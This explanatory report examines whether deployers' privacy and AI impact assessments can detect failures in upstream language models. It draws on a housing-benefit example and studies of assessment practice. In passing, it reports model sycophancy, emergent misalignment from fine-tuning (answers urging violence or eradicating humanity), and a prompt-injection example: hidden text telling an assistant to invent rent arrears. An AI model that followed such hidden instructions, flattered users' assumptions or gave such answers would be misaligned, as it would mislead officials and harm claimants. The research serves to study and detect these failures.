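# Can deployers' impact assessments detect safety failures in upstream AI models?

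## Who must assess an AI system, and what the assessment contains

An impact assessment is a documented examination of the harm a system could do to people and the measures against that harm. An organisation completes it before it starts using the system. Governments first required these assessments for databases and other technology that holds personal information, and several now require them for artificial intelligence too. The duty usually falls on the organisation that uses the AI system. Very often, that organisation has bought a product built on a language model that another company trained. Whether the buyer's assessment can detect misbehaviour that originates in that model depends first on what the law requires the buyer to examine.

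A public agency that pays housing benefit might buy an office assistant, a program that summarises case files, answers staff questions and drafts letters. The software company that sells the assistant builds it on a language model trained by a second company. That second company is the upstream developer, and it can change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The software company is the supplier. It decides what instructions the model receives, which files it can search and which filters its answers pass through. The agency is the deployer. It uses the assistant under its own authority and is responsible for the letters it sends, but it did not train the model. Some suppliers train their own models, so one company can be both supplier and upstream developer.

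Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the agency is the "controller" and the supplier is normally a "processor", a company that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier here is the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name.

### Three kinds of assessment

Governments and firms have written privacy impact assessments (PIAs) since the 1990s. In the United States, section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a PIA before they develop or buy information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information about identifiable people. The PIA states what information the agency collects and why, how it will use, share and secure that information, and what notice and choice people get. The chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews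 the PIA, and the agency publishes it where practicable. A PIA covers how information enters and moves through a system, but it hardly addresses whether the system's output is true, which matters more for a language model than it did for a database in 2002.

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the European form, and it applies to private firms as well as public bodies. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Such risks include a wrongly refused benefit as well as a leaked file. Typical triggers, according to *EDPB Launches Public Consultation on Harmonized DPIA Template* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), are large-scale processing of sensitive data, systematic monitoring of public places, and automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A DPIA has fewer readers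 than an American PIA because the GDPR contains no general duty to publish, so it may never leave the organisation unless the data protection authority asks for it.

Article 27 of the AI Act of 2024 added the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that help decide who receives a public benefit or that sort job applications. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups of people the system will affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. It then reports the results to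 the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database.

When identifying those risks, the deployer must consider the information the provider supplies with the system. In similar cases, it may also rely on a FRIA from an earlier deployment or an existing impact assessment by the provider. These rules save work, but they also allow a FRIA to be legally complete when all its information about the model comes from the company selling the product.

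In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rule on overlap with data protection. Where a DPIA already meets a FRIA obligation, the deployer may now cross-refer to it or copy in the relevant parts. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the decision to keep the FRIA in EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) but feared that cross-referencing would narrow the assessment to data protection risks. The rule covers only what the DPIA has dealt with, but a busy agency will start from the document it already has, so the contents of a DPIA matter for both assessments.

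### A DPIA from start to finish

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, announced a common template for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) on 14 April 2026 in its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) goes through the template point by point. The template and explainer are both consultation versions. The EDPB took comments until 9 June and planned to finalise the template afterwards, and national authorities would then adopt it as their only template or make their own compatible with it (EDPB, 2026). Controllers can analyse risk by any method, but the template sets the minimum they should write down.

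The agency first decides whether it needs a DPIA. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list nine warning signs, including sensitive data, vulnerable people and innovative technology, and two are normally enough to require a DPIA. A new kind of software that processes benefit claimants' files would easily meet that threshold. The agency then records its reasons and the scope of the assessment, including what it examined, what it left out, and why. An agency could use the scope field to exclude the model's behaviour in a single sentence.

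Next, the agency describes the processing. It lists the personal data and the purposes, traces the data from collection to deletion, and names every processor and sub-processor with their obligations. It also lists the assets that the processing relies on. The EDPB's examples include databases, business applications, "APIs and models", and personnel. (An API lets one program call another, and most suppliers use one to reach a model they do not run themselves.) The agency need not list small, generic or easily replaceable elements individually. Later in the assessment, it must describe its arrangements with processors, including the contract that Article 28 of the GDPR requires, and say whether the safeguards in them work.

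The explainer says little else about bought-in technology. None of its points calls for the model's version, the upstream developer's test results, or a plan for when the supplier switches models. The list of processors covers only those who handle the data. If the supplier runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the upstream developer never receives a claimant's file, so it is not a processor and need not be listed, and the model would appear only as one line in the inventory.

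The agency must then justify the processing. It states its legal basis, explains why it needs each kind of data, and sets requirements for data quality. For each safeguard, it records whether the measure is planned, partly in place or fully implemented, and it may choose the last only with evidence that the measure works as intended. Then it argues that the processing is necessary and proportionate, addressing whether a less intrusive method would do and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to people's rights. Here the EDPB wants evidence that the processing "demonstrably works as intended", at least to the required level. This is the closest the template comes to requiring the agency to test the assistant, though the explainer prescribes no test and leaves the choice of evidence to the controller.

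The assessment records risks in two places, one for harm that arises even when everything works as designed, such as keeping data too long, and one for harm from malfunctions, accidents and attacks. The explainer's illustrations of the second kind are software bugs, wrong access rights, unpatched systems, staff abuse and phishing. Suppose the assistant summarises a claimant's file and mentions a debt that the file does not contain. Nobody designed it to do that, but there is no bug to patch and no intruder. The agency can still enter the risk, because the explainer lists "inaccuracy" as an example of a threat and includes malfunctions among the events to consider. But an assessor who works only from the illustrations might well miss it.

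For each risk the agency estimates likelihood and severity, usually on a scale of two to five levels, and combines them:

risk = likelihood × severity

On a four-point scale, the agency might give the invented debt a severity of 3, because a family could lose a payment, and a likelihood of 2. Multiplying them gives a score of 6 out of 16. The EDPB calls this the inherent risk, although it already assumes the safeguards in the original plan. If the agency counts the supplier's filters among those safeguards, they have already lowered the score. The agency then adds measures, such as a rule that an officer checks every summary against the file, and scores again. If the likelihood falls to 1, the score is 3, which is the residual risk. These scores depend on the agency's estimates. It must explain its scale and method, but it can base the likelihoods on testing, the supplier's brochure or a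 discussion. A bad likelihood estimate does less damage where the possible harm is very severe, because under one footnote such a risk may be unacceptable however rarely the agency expects it to occur.

Before the decision, the agency records the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and what it did about that advice. It also records the views of the people concerned or explains why it did not seek them. A responsible official then approves the document and decides whether to abandon the processing, consult the authority, proceed as planned, or proceed on stated conditions. The GDPR also requires the agency to review the assessment if the risks change.

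Article 36 requires the agency to consult the regulator if the DPIA shows a high risk that the agency cannot reduce. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for complex cases, and it can forbid the processing. But whether consultation happens depends on the agency's own risk scoring. An agency that underestimates how often a model fails will judge the remaining risk tolerable, and the regulator will not learn of the project through consultation.

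### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Who must act | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Government Act, section 208 | US federal agencies | PIA | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | Controllers, public and private | DPIA; consultation if high risk remains | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk AI | FRIA | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
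| OMB memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies with "high-impact" AI | Testing and an AI impact assessment | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers of AI that materially influences decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like | Notices, explanations and human review; no impact assessment | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations of 2025 | Larger for-profit businesses | Risk assessment, including for automated "significant decisions" | In force since January 2026; existing uses have until the end of 2027 |

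An ordinary office assistant is much more likely to trigger the privacy rules than the AI rules. The privacy rules depend on whether personal data is involved, and an assistant that reads case files handles a lot of it. Article 27 and the American memo depend on the decision that the AI supports. A general assistant for drafting and searching is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. But if the housing agency itself used such an assistant to decide claims, Article 25 of the AI Act could make the agency the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties.

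The FRIA requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems already on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation's explanation of this grace period does not address whether replacing the model in an otherwise unchanged product counts as a significant change. If a supplier replaces its model every few months, the answer could determine whether its private customers must carry out a FRIA at all.

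Neither Article 35 nor Article 27 mentions testing a model. The American memo, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), does require agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, even if they cannot see the code, the model or the data. They can query the service and observe its outputs, which engineers call black-box access, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The separate impact assessment covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model's capability, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

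These requirements apply only where the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The OMB definition of an AI system also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. It is unclear whether the definition covers an AI assistant built into a word processor.

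Agencies have read "principal basis" narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, advised that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the justification for the decision comes from that official. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still be subject to none of the safeguards. The objection looks right when the goal is to catch model failures, because a misleading summary does harm when the reviewer trusts it, and an agency that skips the testing has little idea how often its summaries mislead.

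Before its 2024 act took effect, Colorado repealed the requirement that deployers run risk management programmes and conduct impact assessments (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado scales back AI law with targeted implications for health care*, 2026). Under the replacement act, a deployer must tell people when it uses a covered system, explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer human review on request. The developer must give the deployer documentation that includes known limitations (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A pending legal challenge by xAI, an AI company, could delay the new act's start date (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). California still requires assessments, under its privacy law. A business there must weigh the risks before it starts using automated technology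 to decide on hiring or lending. These rules do not bind public agencies, so the housing office in the example would not have to conduct an assessment.

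## Which failures come from the model, and what it means to detect one

When the housing agency's assistant reports a debt that the claimant does not have, the cause might be the language model, the way the supplier connected it to the agency's files, or an officer who uploaded the wrong document. The claimant suffers the same harm in each case, but the remedy differs. The agency can train the officer and press the supplier to fix the connection, but only the upstream developer can change the model.

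A model-level failure is harmful or unreliable behaviour caused by the trained model, so it can appear for any deployer of that model. A system-level failure comes from what surrounds the model, such as access rights, filters, the search that selects files, or the standing instructions (the system prompt). Staff can also misuse a system that works as intended. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes malicious use, which is using AI to harm others, from improper use, which is relying on it for professional work without properly reviewing the output. For example, an official might use the assistant maliciously to forge letters, or improperly by pasting an unread summary into a decision.

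Many failures have more than one cause. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sort the failures of AI agents into model level and system level by "primary locus", which need not be the only cause. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, labelled 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. They found unreliable models in 50.3% of the cases, harmful or biased output in 32.4%, irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9% and malicious use in 27.7%. The shares add up to 141%, so many incidents have at least two labels. The invented debt could easily be such a case, if the model produced it and an officer let it through.

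### Would another deployer see it?

A working test is whether the failure would persist if another deployer, such as a bank, used the same model with its own instructions, documents and filters. If the bank's summaries also contain invented debts, the cause is probably the model. Otherwise, the agency should look first at its own system.

The comparison needs many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The failure rate may also change with the model's surroundings, so the bank need not see the failure exactly as often as the agency does. A filter can also hide a failure without fixing it. If the bank blocked every answer containing a sum of money, it would see no invented debts, even though the model would still produce them just as often.

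An agency can rarely use a bank's system, but it can approximate the comparison by sending the same file directly to the model through an API. To do this, it must know which model and version the supplier uses, but the EDPB's draft template does not call for this information.

The test can mislead when the fault lies in the servers that run the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three infrastructure faults that worsened answers from Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, between early August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some outputs contained odd characters or broken code. Deployers with nothing else in common could have encountered these faults, so the test would have wrongly indicated a model failure. Running the model on separate servers would show whether the model or the original servers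 were at fault, but that is practical mainly when the weights are public or several hosts offer the model.

### Four hard cases

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) classifies hallucination, or fluent but false output, as an error that arises inside the model even when the prompt is correct. An invented fact about a person is therefore a model-level failure if the model received the right file and nothing else. But if the search step fetched the file of another claimant with the same name, the summary would be an accurate account of the wrong document. The two summaries could look identical to the officer, so the agency needs a log of the text the model received to tell them apart.

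Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, is harder to notice. An officer who types "she hid some income, didn't she?" may get a yes whatever the file contains. The tendency usually comes from training, so other deployers would meet it too. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the update had made the model sycophantic. A system prompt that asks for a supportive tone can make the problem worse. The agency could ask the question twice under neutral instructions, once suggesting that the claimant hid income and once suggesting that she declared everything. If the assistant agrees both times, the model is the likely cause. Few officers would think to try this, because they got the answer they expected.

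Suppose a landlord submits a document with white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to report rent arrears that do not exist. Engineers call this prompt injection. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026) discusses it among failures that spread across components rather than appearing in a single output. The bank would probably inherit the model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in documents, but the damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only summarise might mislead an officer, while one that can send email might also leak the file. The agency should record the weakness and the permissions as separate risks, because it can restrict the permissions itself.

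An assistant that shows a clerk a colleague's disciplinary file is the clearest system-level failure of the four. The search step gave the model a file the clerk had no right to open. Correct access rights would have kept the file from reaching the model, and replacing the model would not fix the leak.

### When the deployer changes the model

Some deployers fine-tune a model, which means they train it further on their own examples and so change its weights. The housing agency might do this with old decision letters to teach the assistant its house style. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a narrow change of this kind sometimes has broad effects.

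Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some answers told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money or advocated eradicating humanity.

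A language model acting as judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 on coherence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) says the original study reported misalignment in 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%, which is the fairer figure. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code and did not see the effect, so the flawed training answers caused it, not fine-tuning itself.

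Flawed code is one of many triggers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training GPT-4o on generated sets of wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects made it broadly misaligned in every case. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In mixes of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Further training on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment. Data written by people, as an agency's old letters would be, seldom caused broad misalignment unless the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

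Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less common in other models. Of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of two runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early avoided the problem while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was learning. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models they tried, and early stopping could not prevent it without losing more of the skill. Part of this result may come from overlap between the training data and the test questions, because the questions concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice bears on directly. Domingues and colleagues exclude questions on the training subject to avoid counting more bad medical advice as emergent misalignment.

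Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity associated with toxic or sarcastic characters, and suggest that the training amplifies a persona the model had already learned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of that data in the original model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, such as by recasting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If they are right, someone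 with access to the activations could roughly predict where a fine-tuned model will go wrong, but a deployer with black-box access could not make the measurement.

The bank would see the misbehaviour if it used the agency's fine-tuned version, but not if it used the original. The failure is at the model level because its cause lies in the weights, but the agency introduced it by fine-tuning and is in effect the upstream developer of its own version. The agency would therefore need to test the model before and after fine-tuning, both on letters and on questions unrelated to housing benefit. Even these tests could miss an early change. Wang and colleagues saw the internal "toxic persona" pattern strengthen when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's answers still scored 0% for misalignment.

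### Naming, observing and attributing

Naming a failure means listing it as something that might happen, observing it means seeing it happen in this system, and attributing it means tracing it to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, illustrates how these differ in difficulty.

In the spring of 2026 users complained that the assistant had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Any customer could have named that risk before buying the product, and without access to it, by writing "answers may become less reliable" in a risk table. People who build software on other companies' models are commonly aware of such risks. Gao and colleagues surveyed 86 of them, and 87% rated a model's reliability as a very or extremely important concern. But of the 16 developers they interviewed, only five described studying information about a model's risks, and eight relied on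 the companies that made it to follow good practice. One said that with Meta "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

Observing the decline took more work. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. An observer also needs to know what a correct answer looks like. Domingues and colleagues score hallucination and sycophancy against a reference answer or known fact. To do the same, the housing agency would need officers to write correct summaries of a sample of files before testing the assistant.

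Anthropic traced the complaints about the decline to three changes in the product, not to the model itself. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. The API that other companies use to reach the same models was unaffected, so a customer who repeated its tasks there might have guessed that the product was at fault. But Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug alone, even with its own source code and engineers, which a deployer would not have.

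Sometimes the only account of what caused a failure comes from a company with an interest in the answer. After the Grok chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", its developer xAI blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI may well be right, but outsiders could check only if they had the prompt and could run the model without it.

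Observing a failure is often enough for a purchasing decision. An agency that finds invented debts in one summary out of 50 can refuse the product without knowing why they occur. Attributing the failure to the model matters more for getting the model repaired and warning its other deployers.

### Four conditions for an assessment to help

An assessment protects people from a model-level failure only if the deployer completes it in time (T), looks for that failure (L), is able to observe it (O) and acts on the result (A). The chance that all four happen is:

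P(T, L, O and A) = P(T) × P(L | T) × P(O | T, L) × P(A | T, L, O)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(L | T) is the chance that the deployer looks for the failure given that it does the assessment in time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of deployers finish in time, half of those look for the failure, and 30% of those who look are able to see it. The chance of detection is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%, which is lower than the chance of success at any single step because the probabilities multiply. If half of the deployers that detect the failure act on it, the chance that detection changes anything is 6%.

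The formula is exact as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The usual mistake is to use overall averages, which ignores that some deployers do better than others at every step. In the table below, half the deployers are careful and half are careless, and the averages for the four steps match the example.

| Deployers | In time | Looks | Observes | Acts | Detection | Detection and action |
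|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful half | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% | 32% |
| Careless half | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| All | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20.6% | 16.1% |

The true rate of detection followed by action is 16%, whereas multiplying the averages gives only 6%. This protection is uneven, though, and a claimant whose housing agency is in the careless half has almost none.

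Correlation can also lower the chance of detection. A deployer that assesses a product early enough to reject it may not yet have a working copy to test. If early assessors have a 10% chance of observing the failure, detection in the original example falls from 12% to 4%. Testing is easier once the product is installed, but by then the agency may have signed the contract. Assessments can also go out of date, as one completed in February 2026 would have come before all three changes to Claude Code.

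One advantage of model-level failures is that many deployers have a chance to catch the same fault. If 20 deployers each had an independent 12% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. But their chances are unlikely to be independent. If all 20 use the same template and rely on the same supplier's documents, they will tend to miss the same things. Even if one deployer finds the failure, the others benefit only if it tells someone.

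### From privacy assessments to AI assessments

AI assessments are too new to provide good estimates of the four probabilities, but privacy assessments have a long record. That record is relevant because the two kinds of assessment have largely the same authors, templates and incentives. A data protection officer who writes an agency's DPIA will probably also work on its AI assessment, starting from a similar form and working for managers who want the product running. If an organisation finishes its privacy assessments late or ignores their findings, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a language model.

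This argument is strongest for timing and action, which depend mostly on the organisation. It is weaker for looking, because a privacy template directs attention to data rather than false output. It is weakest for observing, which depends on the technology.

The privacy record may also make AI assessments look more effective than they are, because a deployer controls much of its own data flow but not the model's behaviour. The housing agency can trace where a file goes, keep it for less time or remove a field. If it finds that the model invents debts, it can add checks, restrict the use or reject the product, but it cannot retrain the supplier's model. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, argue that the AI Act's division between provider and deployer itself creates black boxes. They worked with an external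 auditor on a recruitment tool at a large public organisation and examined both the provider's system and the deployer's hiring process. An agency that assesses a product alone would normally see only its own side in that much detail. Their paper supports the point about access, but it does not measure how many failures the method catches.

There is a good argument that the privacy record is too pessimistic a guide for AI models. A supplier can collect data out of its customers' sight, whereas anyone with access to a model can send it prompts and read the answers. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, tested five publicly available models on the journalistic task of writing about Donald Trump's false claim in a 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They varied the editorial stance and looked for articles that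 repeated the claim uncorrected, left it out or denied it without evidence. They could judge the models by their outputs alone, and a newspaper could do much the same before adopting a model.

But Raman and colleagues had already chosen the failure and knew the correct answer, which is much of the work of detecting one, and access to a prompt box provides neither. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 developers, 14 of whom tested for model failures, but for some this meant trying a few randomly selected questions. Such a test might reveal that a model often invents debts, but it would probably miss a failure that appears once in several thousand answers or only on subjects the agency never thought to ask about. The ease of prompting is therefore an advantage over privacy work for common and easily recognised failures, but it helps much less with rare or unexpected ones, where the deployer's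 lack of control over the model matters more.

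## How often, how early and how well privacy assessments have been done

A DPIA has little influence on a purchase if the agency finishes it after signing the contract, and even one finished on time will miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. Organisations have been writing privacy assessments for long enough to provide evidence on both their timing and their thoroughness, but that evidence is patchy, mainly because hardly anyone has a complete list of the systems that need an assessment. Estimates of the share that get one therefore vary a good deal depending on who makes them.

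### How many systems get one

Some of the best early figures come from US federal agencies, which reported on their PIAs to the OMB. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), cite the numbers for fiscal 2006, about four years after Congress created the duty. Across the government, 16% of the systems that agencies admitted were covered had no complete or current PIA. The agencies differed enormously:

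| Agency | Covered systems reported to have a complete or current PIA, fiscal 2006 |
|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development | 254% |
| State | 151% |
| Agriculture | 127% |
| Transportation | 83% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 57% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 50% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 48% |
| Defense | 37% |
| Homeland Security | 24% |

One agency reported assessing 254% of its systems, and the State Department reported 151%. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute these impossible scores to differences in terminology and suspect that the scores also skew the government-wide figure. A high score was also a poor guide to what the public could read. Half the PIAs listed on the State Department's website were unavailable there, and the department had issued none for some of its most sensitive border programmes.

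A low score can be misleading as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the privacy office at the Department of Homeland Security in *DHS Privacy Office* (2007). The office had introduced written guidance, a template, training and a procedure for finding systems that needed a PIA. The number of such systems rose from 46 in fiscal 2005 to a projected 188 in fiscal 2007. With those totals, a department that had completed 46 PIAs in both years would have seen its coverage drop from 100% to 24% only because it had discovered 142 more systems. Homeland Security's score, the worst in the table, may therefore be low partly because the department searched honestly, while a department that never searched could report full coverage.

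Fourteen agencies told GAO that they used outside bodies' facial recognition systems in criminal investigations. GAO reported in 2021 that 13 of them, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, did not know which of these systems their employees used. In Marketplace's *Not even the government knows the full extent* (2021), Gretta Goodwin, who worked on the report, said that officials at one agency first told GAO that their employees did not use such systems. They then polled the staff and learned of more than 1,000 searches.

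Nobody at that agency knew there was anything to assess, so a better template would not have helped. GAO recommended that the 13 agencies track outside systems and assess the risks. A year later, only three had set up the tracking, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use increasing at US federal agencies faster than oversight*. GAO's list of open recommendations shows that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had still not done its risk assessment as of March 2026. Language models make untracked use easier, since a housing officer can paste a claimant's file into a chatbot without anyone buying anything.

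The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates the EU's own institutions, which have had a DPIA duty much like the GDPR's since December 2018. In February 2020 it wrote to all their data protection officers and received 40 replies. Most institutions had not finished any DPIAs, and only four of 39 had finished more than two.

Most of them were not necessarily breaking the law. The duty covers only high-risk processing, and operations that the EDPS had approved under the older rules had a grace period until the end of 2020. Many institutions had also screened their projects and found none that met the threshold. But the screening was sometimes poor. The EDPS looked at 26 screening forms and templates and concluded that for some institutions the exercise was mere box-ticking. One institution had ticked "no" in every box without explaining its answers. Another had screened a scheme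 for monitoring staff health during the Covid-19 pandemic, which recorded the symptoms of people in employees' households. It answered "no" to the question about vulnerable people, although households often include children. Institutions that screen this way will report few DPIAs because they believe most of their projects don't need one.

A later survey found much more activity. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 usable replies in March and April 2025 from people who had taken part in DPIAs. In the previous year, 34% of the respondents' organisations had carried out two to four DPIAs and another 31% had carried out five to ten. But the researchers recruited through professional associations and privacy networks, so organisations that ignore the duty to carry out DPIAs were very unlikely to have answered.

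In Australia, the privacy advocate Roger Clarke started from a list of projects instead of a list of assessments, so he could also count projects that had no assessment. He took 72 national security initiatives introduced since 2001 and looked for evidence that anyone had carried out a privacy impact assessment (PIA). Salinger Privacy's *How to bake a PIA* (2015) summarises his finding that agencies did not do PIAs routinely, and mostly did not do them properly when they did. National security is probably a harsh test, since secrecy gives agencies both a reason and an excuse to skip PIAs.

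New York City has tried a duty specific to AI. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

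Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but nobody can tell from that how many broke the law. The law applies only where the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot distinguish a firm that ignored the law from one that concluded it was exempt. The city's enforcers did not resolve the question either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

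The American rule on high-impact AI has the same weakness, because agencies decide whether the AI is "a principal basis" for a decision. We should expect low counts when the organisation that would have to do the work also decides whether the duty applies, and outsiders will find those counts hard to challenge.

### How late they come

The FBI's use of facial recognition is the best-documented case of late privacy impact assessments (PIAs). The bureau completed a PIA in 2008, while planning a system to search its photographs by face. GAO found in 2016 that the FBI had not updated this PIA promptly when the system changed significantly. The FBI had also set up a unit to run face searches for its investigators before publishing a PIA for that unit. An advocacy article in Common Dreams (2016) puts the delays at seven years for the update and three years for the unit's PIA. Three years after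 its 2016 report, GAO found that the Justice Department and the FBI had fully carried out only one of its six recommendations on the technology and had taken no action on three.

Homeland Security officials developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks. Bamberger and Mulligan quote GAO's warning that the department might later have to add the missing controls at considerable cost. The law clearly required these agencies, which handled some of the government's most sensitive data, to assess privacy risks first.

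Such cases also occur outside American policing. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of how organisations use PIAs. It found reports of assessments written after the fact, or when changes had become limited and costly. An assessment is of little use once an organisation has settled the design, committed its staff and spent most of the money. Some practitioners believe their employers misunderstand what a PIA is for.

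When an organisation buys a product, better discipline alone would not ensure that the DPIA is done early enough. Data protection officers told the EDPS that they could not always do a DPIA before signing a contract, because they needed the contractor's help and the contractor had no obligation to give it until it had signed. One proposed a contract that required the contractor to cooperate and was conditional on a successful DPIA before processing started. Another thought the DPIA could follow the signature, with the first interim payment perhaps depending on it. The first arrangement is clearly safer, because under the second the buyer has already chosen the product and only a payment is in dispute.

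The housing agency could ease the problem by paying for a trial on made-up claimants under a contract it can leave, which would let it test the system before committing to it.

An early DPIA may not describe the finished product. One respondent to the EDPS survey advised checking that it still does, since developers add and remove functions during testing. AI products also change after launch, so review matters as much as the first assessment. Hansen and colleagues asked when organisations review their DPIAs, and respondents could choose several answers. A change to the process was named by 59%, and a change to the information system by 52%. Another 55% said they review at least once a year, and 7% said they never do. Almost half did not name a system change as a trigger. In those organisations, a supplier could replace the language model behind an assistant and the DPIA might stay the same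 until the next scheduled review, if there was one.

None of these sources reports how often PIAs were completed on time. The US figure for 2006 implies that 84% of covered systems had a PIA, but it includes PIAs written late and comes from agencies that sometimes reported rates above 100%, so it is best treated as an optimistic upper limit on timely completion.

### How good the research is

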